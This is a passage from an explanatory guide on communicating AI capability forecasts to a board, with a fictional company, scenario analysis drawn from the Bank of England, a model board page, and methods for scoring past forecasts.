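The chance of being in time is 72%, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale. But "likely to be in time" is even more reassuring than "unlikely to be late", because it doesn't mention lateness. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving both sides, as the board page already does with numbers. Giving both in words alone would help little, since a board that reads "unlikely to be late and likely to be in time" still doesn't know how large the risk is.

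Adding the range would make the term clearer:

"It is unlikely (0–33%) that the safeguards will be late."

The experiments suggest that more directors would now understand the term as the manager intended. An attentive director might notice that 33% is above the board's limit and ask for the exact figure. But the forecaster already has that figure, which the manager has replaced with a range that includes zero. The range could also mislead directors into thinking every value from 0% to 33% is plausible, when the range only defines the term.

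The best version leaves out the likelihood term:

"If models keep improving at their recent pace, there is about a 30% chance that the safeguards will be late and a 70% chance that they will be ready in time. The board's limit on the chance of being late is 20%."

Directors can see at once that the risk is too high. The sentence follows the page's rule of rounding to the nearest 5%, and the rounding doesn't change the decision here. The sentence is longer, and somebody will still shorten it in conversation, but the short version, "about 30%, and our limit is 20%", is easy to remember.

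Like rounding, a likelihood term can exaggerate a change or hide one. On the IPCC's scale, the rise from 28% to 38% when the forecaster allows for a change of pace would turn "unlikely" into "about as likely as not". A rise from 3% to 32% would stay within "unlikely", though it matters far more to a board with a 20% limit.

Likelihood terms are still useful when the forecaster has no precise figure, for instance for a minor risk that nobody has simulated. Writing "unlikely (10% to 30%)" is then more honest than writing "19%". The company should put its own range beside the term each time and make sure that no limit set by the board falls within that range.

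### A confidence level for a short trend

The 28% depends on several claims, and the evidence for some is better than for others. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. The forecaster can do the same with the claims behind her forecast:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months | Medium | Medium | Medium |
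| They will keep doing so for the next year | Medium | Low | Low |
| The danger begins at about 160 hours | Limited | Low | No level |

For the recent trend, the forecaster has measurements of many models, but mostly from one set of tasks. The newest models are near the limit of what those tasks can measure. Several organisations have published doubling times of about four months. She should check whether they used the same test results, because analyses of the same data are not independent evidence. METR's figures also depend heavily on where the trend starts.

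The length of the trend gives some support to the second claim, but forecasters disagree about whether the pace is changing. The company has little evidence for the claim about the danger threshold beyond its own argument, which informed people could reasonably dispute. Under the IPCC's rules, such a claim should get only the description "limited evidence, low agreement".

Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each member write down a judgement before discussion. The forecaster could ask four or five colleagues to fill in the table separately, including someone who doesn't report to the managers responsible for releasing the model. If their grades differ, she should record the disagreement instead of averaging the grades. The company should also keep a short record of the reasons for each grade, which the IPCC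 calls a traceable account, so that directors can later see what has changed.

The forecast as a whole can hardly deserve more confidence than its weakest part. Taken literally, the IPCC's rules would then keep the 28% off the page, because authors should have high or very high confidence before they give the probability of an event. In practice the IPCC isn't so strict, as its statement about warming above 6°C shows. For the company, leaving out the number would be worse than printing it with a warning, since directors would guess a number of their own. The warning could read:

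"Our confidence in this figure is low, because the trend is short and the threshold is our own judgement. The chance of being late is about 60% if the danger begins at 80 hours instead of 160, and about 9% if it begins at 320. Tests on defended networks would help us find out where it begins."

Directors who read only "low confidence" would be tempted to discount the forecast. The two other percentages show that the forecast could be too high or too low, and the board learns from the last sentence what it could pay for. The forecaster should also say when confidence has changed but the probability hasn't. If new tests confirmed the 160-hour threshold, the chance of being late might stay at 28%, but the board would have less reason to wait for more evidence before acting.

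A low confidence grade shouldn't keep a serious risk off the page. *Uncertainty* gives the example of the IPCC's 2007 report, which left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its assessment, though it noted the omission. Someone planning a sea wall from the middle of the projected range would have built it too low for the worst cases. The later guidance encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. For the fictional company, a sudden doubling of the pace of progress is such an outcome. The evidence about it is poor, but a doubling would raise the chance of being late to about 92%, so it belongs on the page.

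### Colours and risk matrices

Many boards see risks rated by colour, often green for acceptable, amber for worrying and red for urgent. A risk matrix is a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and the severity of the consequences along the other. Colours are an even coarser vocabulary than the IPCC's, since there are usually only three.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Many different risks end up in the same cell. A matrix can also give a worse rating to the smaller of two risks. Suppose a company divides likelihood at 33% and 66%, and calls a loss of $10 million to $100 million "medium":

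| Risk | Chance | Loss | Average loss | Cell | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | $95 million | $30 million | Low likelihood, medium loss | Green |
| B | 34% | $11 million | $4 million | Medium likelihood, medium loss | Amber |

Risk A costs about eight times as much on average, but the board would attend to risk B first. Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more likely risks are the less severe ones. AI companies may well face risks like this, with frequent small misuse and rare catastrophes.

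Severity ratings are especially doubtful for capability forecasts because, without an agreed estimate of what a large cyberattack would cost, the forecaster would have to choose the severity category by judgement. Directors would then see only the matrix colour produced by combining a rough likelihood with an even rougher severity rating.

Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Colours help a board with 30 risks to review in an afternoon, because directors can find the few that need discussion, see whether any has changed since the last meeting, and then ask for the details. Many boards already use colours, so if a forecaster refuses to supply one, someone else may choose it for her.

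A colour works best when it marks a limit that the board has already set. For the fictional company, green could mean up to a 10% chance of being late, amber more than 10% and up to 20%, and red anything over the 20% limit. Red would then mean that the board must vote to add resources, delay training or accept the extra risk. A red rating could serve the same purpose as the control limits on the hospital charts. The company should choose the boundaries before it sees the forecast, so that a manager can't move one slightly to turn a red risk amber.

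Allowing for a change of pace raises the risk considerably, from 28% to 38%, but the board can't see this from the colour because both figures are red on this scale. The coloured box should always include the number, along with the word "red" for directors who can't easily distinguish the colours. It could read "Red: about 40% chance of being late, limit 20%".

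## Adding scenarios when one distribution misleads

The fictional company's page shows a 40% chance of being late. Almost half of that comes from the possibility that models start improving twice as fast, which the forecaster thinks is only 20% likely. Directors can't see this from a single probability or a single fan chart, but the forecaster can show it by adding scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen if its stated assumptions held, and it may or may not come with a probability.

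### When forecasters fall into camps

One distribution can represent forecasters who differ only on details, but in 2026 forecasters of advanced AI differ on much more. In a recent update, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thought that an AI able to take over the programming at an AI company (an "automated coder") would probably arrive by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported a median of 2050 for general AI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A company that averaged the two dates would plan for 2038 or 2039, which represents neither group's view.

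The two groups were also forecasting different things. One group forecast an automated coder, which has to do only one kind of work, while the Institute's panel forecast an AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The 2050 median also assumes that such an AI arrives before 2100. Someone who gives that an 80% chance would put the chance of its arriving by 2050 at 40%, not 50%. Before the company's forecaster decides that two camps disagree, she should ask both the same question, such as when a model will reach a time horizon of 160 hours.

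Suppose half of her colleagues expect time horizons to double every two months and the other half expect them to double every eight. The median lead times are 7.5 and 30 months, respectively. Their average is about 19 months, which would leave seven months to spare after 12 months of safeguard work. But the safeguards will probably be more than four months late if the first group is right, and the company will probably have 18 months to spare if the second group is right.

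Averaging the probabilities makes more sense than averaging the dates. The first camp puts the chance of being late at 92% and the second puts it at 1%, so a board that trusts both equally should put it at just under half. The board can reasonably compare that figure with a limit, although it isn't the estimate of any of the forecasters.

Directors who see only the combined figure won't know what it depends on. Scenarios are especially useful when the outcome depends on one identifiable event, as it does with the company's new training method, because the company will eventually find out which scenario it is in.

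### The Bank of England's scenarios A, B and C

War in the Middle East drove up energy prices in early 2026, and nobody knew how long the disruption would last. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (April 2026) gave three scenarios for the British economy and did not make any of them its central projection. The scenarios differed mainly in energy prices and in second-round effects, which occur when higher energy prices lead workers to seek higher wages and companies to raise other prices.

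| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel | Peaks at $108, ends at $72 | Peaks at $108, ends at $81 | Peaks at $130, ends at $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | A little over 3.5% | A little over 3.5% | Over 6% |
| Inflation after three years | A little below 2% | Close to 2% | About 2.5% |

The Bank also worked out how interest rates might respond in each scenario under simple policy rules. It pointed out that these rules assume everyone knows which scenario will unfold. The Monetary Policy Committee had to set interest rates without knowing that, and voted 8–1 to leave them unchanged. Each member explained in the minutes how they had taken the scenarios into account. A company that attaches an action to each scenario has the same difficulty, so it also needs early signs of which scenario is unfolding.

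Committee member Alan Taylor argued two months later, in *Central reservations* (2026), that scenarios should add to a central forecast and could not replace it. Scenarios don't give readers a baseline probability distribution, so readers can't tell how much weight each path deserves. If the Bank doesn't state a central view, markets and commentators may supply their own. Taylor also argued that the Bank can't avoid having a central case, because it needs one to compare against when it builds a high or low scenario.

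Taylor credited Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, with another objection, that people may wrongly assume the middle scenario is the central one when the number of scenarios is odd. Here the middle scenario was B. Taylor reconstructed the forecast that the Bank's traditional method would have produced in April, and its inflation path ran between A and B. A reader who took B as the central forecast would therefore have expected somewhat more inflation than the traditional method implied.

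At least one analyst did settle on B. Before the Bank's July decision, LiveSquawk's *BoE Set To Hold Rates As Markets Focus On Vote Split* quoted her argument that the economy "currently sits in Scenario B". This is weak evidence for Goodhart's worry, since she may have compared all three scenarios with the data and found that B fitted best.

Energy prices and second-round effects also both rose from scenario A to B and from B to C, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the extra inflation came from each. Taylor showed all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. Energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year. Second-round effects mattered more in the second and third years, so they are a poor early sign.

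Taylor thought the Bank could use more scenarios when uncertainty is high, and suggested supporting them with guidance on how likely each outcome is.

### Checking scenarios against a distribution

In July 2026, Bank staff published a way to test whether a set of scenarios covers the main risks. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, applied "scenario synthesis", a method developed by Adrian and colleagues, to A, B and C. It works like this:

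1. Choose a reference distribution that represents the overall risks. The staff tried several and reported results for one, the inflation that British companies expected a year ahead. They fitted a smooth curve through five points of the companies' survey answers.
2. Turn each scenario from a single path into a distribution, with a spread around the path.
3. Mix the scenario distributions, and adjust the weight on each until the mixture matches the reference as closely as possible.
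4. Compare the mixture with the reference at the low end, in the middle and at the high end, to find risks that no scenario covers.
5. Leave out a scenario and repeat the comparison, to see what it contributed.

The weights are chosen so that the mixture of scenarios matches the companies' own forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies see a 30% chance of inflation above 4%, while scenario B's distribution gives it a 10% chance and C's gives it 70%. Putting two-thirds of the weight on B and one-third on C produces the companies' 30%. The real method matches the whole distribution instead of a single point.

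For inflation, the best mixture had nearly two-thirds of the weight on scenario B, one-third on C and almost none on A. With all three scenarios, coverage was 99% at the low end, in the middle and at the high end, meaning that 99 out of 100 outcomes drawn from each part of the companies' distribution would look statistically consistent with the mixture. Without C, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%.

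Brignone and colleagues conclude that all three scenarios are needed to cover the risks to inflation. The figures support this for scenario C but hardly for scenario A, which had almost no weight, and they didn't report results without it. Scenario A may have mattered more with other reference distributions.

The staff did a similar exercise for interest rates, using the rates the Bank's model recommended in each scenario. The reference distribution came from the prices of financial options. In the mixture of scenarios, A and B together had 60% of the weight and C had 40%. The mixture covered 94% of the upper half of the reference distribution with C included, but only 41% without it. The full mixture had two humps, one for A and B and another for C, so a single central path would have hidden the split.

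Directors could easily mistake these weights for probabilities. C had a third of the weight for inflation, yet according to Taylor, Bank staff had set its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what option prices implied, meaning about a one-in-20 chance of prices that high or higher. The one-third measures how much of C's distribution the mixture needs to match companies' expectations of inflation, so it is compatible with the one-in-20 chance. Brignone and colleagues say that policymakers may disagree with the reference distribution and give the scenarios different weights.

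The method would be circular if the fictional company used its own forecast as the reference, because the synthesis would return the weights that the company's forecaster had already given to the slower, present and faster trends. To avoid this, she would have to ask outside forecasters for their distributions of the lead time. The synthesis could then show whether they see a risk that her scenarios leave out, such as an even sharper acceleration.

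### What the Bank did next

The Bank of England restored its central forecast within three months. Its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented a central projection with a fan chart, plus a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario. The Bank said it had chosen the scenarios partly on the basis of its staff's synthesis work. Unlike the earlier labels A, B and C, these names show which way each scenario departs from the central projection. The Bank still gave the scenarios no numerical probabilities, though it judged strong inflationary pressures to be a greater risk than weak ones. The fan chart didn't show this imbalance because the Bank based it only on past forecast errors.

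In July, the Bank of England projected that inflation would peak at about 3% in its milder scenario, 3.2% in its central projection and 4.5% in its adverse scenario. By the November issue of its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), energy prices had risen much further and the Bank expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027. *Bank of England hebt Zinsen erstmals seit Beginn des Iran-Kriegs an* (Hannon) gives the exact forecast as a peak of 4.9%. The main forecast had risen above the adverse scenario's peak in a little over three months.

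The adverse scenario may still have been well chosen, because the Bank had said in July that even higher inflation was possible, though less likely. But readers can easily take "adverse" to mean "the worst that could happen". A company should say roughly how likely it is that the outcome will fall beyond its most extreme scenario.

The November forecast also depended heavily on one event, a settlement of the conflict. It assumed an oil price of $108 a barrel, and Hannon reported that a settlement before the end of the year would bring inflation down faster than forecast. Later in the month, oil was already about 10% cheaper. Azernews' *Bank of England sees potential for lower inflation* reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said inflation would peak at a lower level if energy prices stayed there. A reader who knew about the $108 assumption could have worked out the direction of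 this change without waiting for the next forecast.

### Three scenarios for the company

In 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommended using forecasts to structure scenarios. The fictional company's forecaster can do this by finding the assumption that changes her result most, in her case the pace of progress, and building the scenarios around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range for the years to 2030, in which progress could slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically.

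She changes only the doubling time, which avoids the difficulty with A, B and C. The threshold stays at 160 hours and the safeguards still take 12 months to build.

| | Slower trend | Same trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Probability | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Median lead time | 30 months | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 80% interval | 18 to 46 months | 9 to 23 months | 4.5 to 11.5 months |
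| Chance of being late | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| Early sign: time horizon of the best model in three months | Under 17 hours | 17 to 24 hours | Over 24 hours |
| Board action | Keep to the 12-month plan | Pay to finish the safeguards about a month sooner | Delay the next training run |

The company's actions follow from the board's limit of a 20% chance that the safeguards will be late. On the same trend, the safeguards would have to be ready in just under 11 months, which might be possible with extra staff. On the faster trend, they would have to be ready in a little over five months. More money is unlikely to shorten a 12-month project that much, so the company would have to pause training for nearly seven months. If it could finish the safeguards in nine months, a pause of about four months would be enough.

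The scenarios also show a weakness in a plan that looks good on average. Finishing the safeguards in nine months would lower the combined chance of being late to about 20%, the board's limit, but the chance would still be 72% on the faster trend. The board has to decide whether its limit applies to the average or to each scenario it considers plausible. Applying it to the average is reasonable if the harm from being late would be bearable. If being late could lead to a catastrophe, a 72% chance in a scenario with a one-in-five probability is hard to accept without a plan for that scenario.

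The early sign has to come soon enough for the board to act. According to the note under the company's fan chart, a review will follow if a model reaches 120 hours within six months. On the faster trend, the median lead time is 7.5 months, so that review could leave the board about six weeks to act. The three-month test comes earlier and compares the new model with today's, which was measured at 12 hours, so any error cancels out if the same tests overstate both results by the same factor.

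There is roughly a 30% chance that the new model's time horizon is over 24 hours. If it is, the probability of the faster trend rises from 20% to about 60%, and the chance of being late rises from 38% to about 90%. If the time horizon is 24 hours or less, the chance of being late falls to about 16%, which is within the board's limit. The board should start work on the safeguards now, because waiting three months would raise the chance of being late to about 55%. But it could leave the decision on delaying training until after the test.

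These figures assume steady progress and exact measurement of the gain. But progress comes in jumps as new models are released, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The sign would therefore distinguish the scenarios less clearly, and the company might not see it at all unless it first builds longer tasks. As a fourth action, the board should pay for those tasks in every scenario.

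### Whether to give the scenarios probabilities

The Bank of England gave no numerical probabilities for its scenarios in April or July, and the company could do the same. The forecaster's 20% for the faster trend is only the opinion of a few colleagues. If directors see that figure, they may spend the meeting arguing about whether it should be 15%, or dismiss the faster trend as unlikely. A manager who wants to avoid a pause could also press for a lower figure. Without probabilities, directors might pay more attention to what they would do in each case.

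However, the board can't check three separate chances of being late against its limit unless it knows how to combine them. If the company doesn't provide weights, directors will probably supply their own. One who takes the middle scenario as the forecast will have 28% in mind, while one who worries most about the faster trend will have 92%, and they may not notice the difference. If the company prints its weights, directors can at least challenge them.

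The forecaster can first check whether the decision depends on the weights. Suppose her colleagues' estimates for the faster trend range from 5% to 60%, with the slower trend kept at 10%. The combined chance of being late then ranges from about 29% to about 64%, always above the limit. Even with the faster trend at zero, the slower trend would need a probability of at least 30% to bring the combined chance below 20%. The board can therefore agree to spend more on the safeguards without settling the argument about pace. The weights matter more for the decision to delay training, because a pause is expensive and the case for it depends mainly on the faster trend.

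Giving probabilities is therefore the better choice for this company, as long as it says whose judgement they are. If colleagues' estimates differ as widely as 5% and 60%, it should print both and the result for each, because an average would again describe nobody's view. No study seems to have tested whether boards decide better with weighted scenarios than with unweighted ones. The company could put the faster trend to the directors like this:

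"Our forecasters see about a 20% chance that models will start improving twice as fast. In that case, the safeguards would probably be late even if we finished them in nine months. We will test our best model again in three months. If its time horizon is over 24 hours, we will ask the board to delay the next training run."

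## Assembling, testing and updating the board page

The fictional company's forecaster now has a headline probability, a range, a fan chart, 20 dots, confidence grades and three scenarios. The directors will also have the rest of a long board paper to read, so she has to keep only what the vote depends on and move everything else to an annex.

### The finished page

> **Safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks.** We ask the board to approve extra engineers for the stronger safeguards, and to agree now on the test result that would make us delay the next training run. There is about a 40% chance that, before the stronger safeguards are ready, our models will be able to carry out cyberattacks that we can't stop, and a 60% chance that the safeguards will be in time. We rate this risk red because the board's limit is 20%. The safeguards will take 12 months with our present staff. Extra engineers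 would cut this to 9 months and the chance of being late to about 20%, which leaves no margin below the board's limit. We expect our models to reach this danger threshold in 7 to 26 months, with a 10% chance that they will reach it sooner and a 10% chance that they will reach it later. They are as likely to reach it before month 14 as after.

*In 8 of 20 equally likely outcomes, the safeguards are late*

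| Months from now | 3–6 | 6–9 | 9–12 | Safeguards ready | 12–15 | 15–18 | 18–21 | 21–24 | 24–27 | 27–30 | Over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | ● | ●●● | ●●●● | ┃ | ●●● | ●●● | ●● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

> Our confidence in this forecast is low because the trend covers only a few years and the threshold is our own judgement. With present staff, the chance that the safeguards will be late is about 65% if models become dangerous at half our threshold, and about 20% if they become dangerous at twice our threshold. The range doesn't allow for the safeguards taking longer than planned. Three more months would raise the chance of their being late from 40% to 55%. The range also leaves out the limits of our tests, which mostly cover software tasks, so models may learn to attack defended networks earlier or later than we expect. We will test for this every month. Our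 best model now completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and we will measure this again in three months. If that task length has more than doubled, the chance that the safeguards will be late will be about 65% even with the extra engineers, and we will ask you to delay the next training run. If it hasn't, the chance will be about 3%. The capability forecasting team made this forecast on 1 December, assuming our present training schedule.

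The request comes first so that directors know what they are reading for. It contains no numbers, so 40% is the first figure they see, and the range comes before the median. The confidence statement follows the numbers it applies to, and the page ends with the test that directors will probably take up first in their next discussion. No experiment seems to have compared orders for a board page, so other arrangements may work as well.

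Some of the wording follows the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit, which recommends putting the key message in a chart's title and using one format for probabilities. The earlier draft's "one-in-ten chance" is therefore now 10%, though the dots still need a count. The 65% and 20% for other thresholds, like the 40%, allow for a change of pace. If they were based on the present trend alone, they would be about 60% and 9%, and directors would unknowingly be comparing two different forecasts. The unrounded chance with extra engineers is 21%, so the forecaster wrote "no margin" instead of claiming that the plan meets the limit.

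She had room for only a few caveats and chose ones that directors can act on. She included the caveat about network attacks because a model's success can depend heavily on the kind of work, and a single time horizon can't show those differences. At OpenAI, coding agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

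The annex has the fan chart, the scenarios with their weights, the unrounded results and the lead times for other trend periods. It also gives the reasons for each confidence grade, lists the unquantified assumptions, and records how earlier forecasts turned out. A director should be able to use the annex to check the page, but should not need it to vote.

### The same facts on a bad page

A manager could use the same forecast to write this:

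> The status of our AI capability outlook is green. Our best model has a time horizon of 12.0 hours, well below the 160-hour threshold, and time horizons are growing by 19% a month. We forecast that our models will reach the threshold in 14.3 months. The stronger safeguards will take 12 months, leaving a buffer of more than two months, so they are unlikely to be late. All forecasts are uncertain (see Annex C). We ask the board to note this report.

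| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Status: green" | There is no stated limit behind the colour. Under the board's own limit it would be red. |
| "well below" | The model is fewer than four doublings away from the threshold. |
| "19% a month" | Most people underestimate growth given as a rate. "Doubling every four months" is clearer. |
| "14.3 months" | This is a single date with no range, and the decimal is meaningless. |
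| "a buffer of more than two months" | The median is not a safe date. There is about a 40% chance that the buffer doesn't exist. |
| "unlikely" | American intelligence analysts would use this word for 38%, but it hides a risk of nearly twice the limit. |
| "subject to uncertainty" | This is true of every forecast and gives directors nothing to act on. |
| "note this report" | The board has nothing to decide. |

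Apart from the colour, hardly anything on this page is false, so a fact-checker might well approve it. Its worst fault is that it leaves out the information directors would need to work out the 40%.

### Testing the page on a few directors

The Toolkit recommends testing whether the audience understands the key message. Someone other than the forecaster could show the page to four directors separately, a week before the meeting. They should have about as long to read it as they would in the meeting, and then answer these questions with the page in front of them:

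| Question | Right answer | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| What do we want you to decide? | Whether to pay for extra engineers, and which test result should make us delay training | The page is for information only |
| With present staff, is the risk within your limit? | No, it is about 40% and the limit is 20% | The company has two months to spare |
| Could our models reach the threshold before month 7? | Yes, there is a 10% chance | The ends of the range are firm limits |
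| If the safeguards took 18 months, how likely would they be to be late? | 70%, because 14 of the 20 dots come before month 18 | The dots show 20 separate events |
| What does "low confidence" mean for the 40%? | The true risk could be well above or well below it | The true risk is probably lower |

A director who guesses has an even chance of getting each yes-or-no question right, so the tester should ask for a reason each time. At the end, the tester could take the page away and ask which number the director would pass on to a colleague. If several directors give the median, "14 months", it is too prominent on the page. The tester should treat wrong answers as faults in the page and keep individual results from the chair, because directors are unlikely to volunteer otherwise.

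Suppose four of a board's ten directors take the test and all answer a question correctly. If three of the ten would misread it, the chance that all three are among the six who didn't take the test is one in six. If only one would misread it, the chance of missing that person is 60%. Four right answers are therefore decent evidence against a widespread misunderstanding, but one or two directors could still misread the question at the meeting. Directors who volunteer for the test may also be better with numbers than the rest.

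One wrong answer is enough reason to recheck the wording, because rewriting a sentence takes little time. But the company will soon run out of directors who haven't seen the page, so it could test the first draft on lawyers or finance staff and save the directors for the final version. A perfect score would show only that directors understand the page. They could still make a poor decision, and the forecast could still be wrong.

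### What to ask the forecaster

A director who understands the page still has to decide how far to trust it. These questions would help:

- What do you gain if the lead time is long, and what do you gain if it is short?
- When did you choose the years for the trend, and what would the lead time be with other years?
- How much of the forecast comes from measurements, and how much from people's impressions?
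- Who outside the company has checked it, what could they see, and who could change their report?
- Which of your colleagues disagrees with you most, and what number would they give?
- How did your earlier forecasts turn out?

A forecast of a long lead time benefits anyone whose bonus or shares depend on releasing the next model on time. The forecaster may gain nothing directly but report to someone who does. Others gain from a forecast of a short lead time, including a head of safety who wants a larger budget or an outside commentator who wants readers. Everyone who knows enough to make the forecast probably has some incentive, and having one doesn't prove bias. The board can ask two people with opposite incentives to choose the inputs separately, then look closely at the inputs on which they differ.

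Employees' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work can differ widely from measurements. According to Infobae, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount, and estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled.

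Outside checks also vary in what they cover. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access for its capability tests. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said the work was not meant to verify the model's compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. A director who hears only that "METR evaluated the model" could easily assume that METR had verified this compliance.

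METR conducted its later study of Anthropic's research while the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic said the evidence it redacted could help competitors. That reason doesn't apply to the company's directors, so they could ask to read the redacted evidence.

### Scoring past forecasts

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's intervals. Suppose the fictional company's forecaster gave 80% intervals for the time horizons of ten new models, and six results fell inside. Her coverage is 60%, so her intervals may be too narrow. But even if each interval had an 80% chance of containing the result, six or fewer of ten independent results would fall inside about 12% of the time.

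The direction of the misses can be more informative. Only one result in ten should be above the upper end of an 80% interval. If all four misses were above it, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because four or more out of ten would land there only about 1% of the time. She would be underestimating progress, and wider ranges alone wouldn't fix that.

Coverage is easy to manipulate. Someone could achieve exactly 80% coverage by giving eight extremely wide ranges and two extremely narrow ones. The annex should therefore also show the width of the ranges.

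The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities for yes-or-no events. It is the average of (p − o)² across all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Forecast for the next three months | Probability | Happened? | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our best model's time horizon more than doubles | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
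| Engineers finish the safeguard design on time | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A model breaks into our practice network | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A competitor releases a model above 16 hours | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Outside testers get past our monitoring | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.19 |

The forecaster did better than someone who always said 50%, but five forecasts are far too few to show that she has any skill. If the first event hadn't happened, her score would have been 0.11.

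The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 40% chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.24. If she says 20% to please a manager, she can expect 0.28. This only works if someone keeps the score and she cares more about it than about pleasing the manager.

Neither measure will help much in judging the 40% at the top of the page. That forecast concerns a single event, and if the board pays for extra engineers, nobody will find out what would have happened with the present staff. The forecaster needs to make smaller forecasts that resolve every few months. She can't assume that if she predicts these well, she can also predict a threshold a year or more away, but her record on them is the best evidence she can collect in time.

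### How the Bank of England reviews its errors

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is a good model for the company's annex. Bernanke had recommended that the Bank's staff highlight their significant errors and the sources of those errors. The staff reviewed forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment from 2015 to 2025. They measured the size of the errors and checked whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low, and whether they had made good use of the information available at the time.

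The Bank's staff measured the size of the errors by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For inflation a year ahead, the typical error was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 in 2022–25. The staff concluded that much of this deterioration came from a more volatile economy, so the larger errors alone don't show a collapse in skill. Over the decade, two simple statistical models made errors 10% to 20% larger than the Bank's, and the average of outside forecasters was also slightly worse.

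In the same comparison, a model that used only past unemployment forecast unemployment better than the Bank did. Its errors were about 20% smaller than the Bank's a year ahead and 70% smaller for the current quarter. Repeated changes to the end date of the government's pandemic job scheme explain part of the gap. The Bank also predicted too much unemployment on average, a pattern that a 2015 evaluation had already found.

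The company needs a simple baseline to compare with its forecaster's judgements. The baseline could take the latest model's time horizon and assume it doubles every four months. If, over time, her judgements are no more accurate than the baseline, she should stop making them.

The Bank's staff also tried to separate the errors caused by unexpected events from those caused by their models. In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4%. By the end of 2022, inflation was 8.2 percentage points higher than forecast. When the staff reran the old forecast with actual energy prices, about half of the gap disappeared, and other global events explained most of the rest. These events did not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, so the staff plan to improve how their models treat wages and expectations.

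If one of the company's models arrives earlier than forecast, the forecaster can rerun her old forecast with the computing power the company actually used. If this closes the gap between the forecast and actual dates, the training schedule changed after she made the forecast. If most of the gap remains, her assumption about the trend was probably wrong.

The Bank evaluated single most likely values, not ranges. A company that gives its board a range should add interval coverage.

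### A panel forecast for the end of 2026

Forecasts about AI are harder to score than forecasts of inflation, because the measurement may change before the forecast is due. In early 2026, the median forecast from a Forecasting Research Institute panel was that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3 hours 24 minutes at the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) presented this as reaching the year-end forecast months early.

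The result was still 18 minutes below the panel's median, though nearly eight months remained. In November, Naam put the same model at about 4 hours, which may be a rounded figure. This seems to be the latest available value, and it is above the median. The panel's forecast could still have been sound, because half of all outcomes should be above the median. Judging it fairly would require the panel's range and more than one question.

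METR's tests may also no longer keep up with the models. The benchmark-based estimates that Naam compares with company data come to about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 for Google. If those are right, the panel's forecast was far too low for benchmark tasks. The much shorter time horizons in the company data don't support that forecast, because the panel wasn't forecasting real research tasks.

The starting point is uncertain too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success as 27 minutes. The rise to 3 hours 6 minutes is almost sevenfold, but METR replaced its task set in between. The new tasks alone raised Opus 4.5's time horizon at 50% success by only 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, so most of the sevenfold rise was probably real.

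Another forecast is hard to score because the outcome itself is uncertain. According to the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two times. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the top of his range matches the bottom of METR's, at 1.3.

A company can avoid some of these arguments by writing down in advance which test, which version and which date will settle each forecast.

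### Reporting a revision

When the forecast changes, directors need to know whether the models changed or only the measurement did. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Putting the corrected figures into an old forecast would have moved its predicted dates later, even though no model had become weaker.

Suppose the fictional company has to make a 20% correction in the same quarter that it tests a new model. The forecaster first applies the corrected method to last quarter's model and only then adds the new result. For simplicity, this table uses the formula for the present pace and a fixed doubling time of four months:

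| Step | Median lead time |
|---|---|
| Last quarter's forecast | 15 months |
| Three months pass | 12 months |
| The correction lowers last quarter's model from 12 to 9.6 hours | 13 months |
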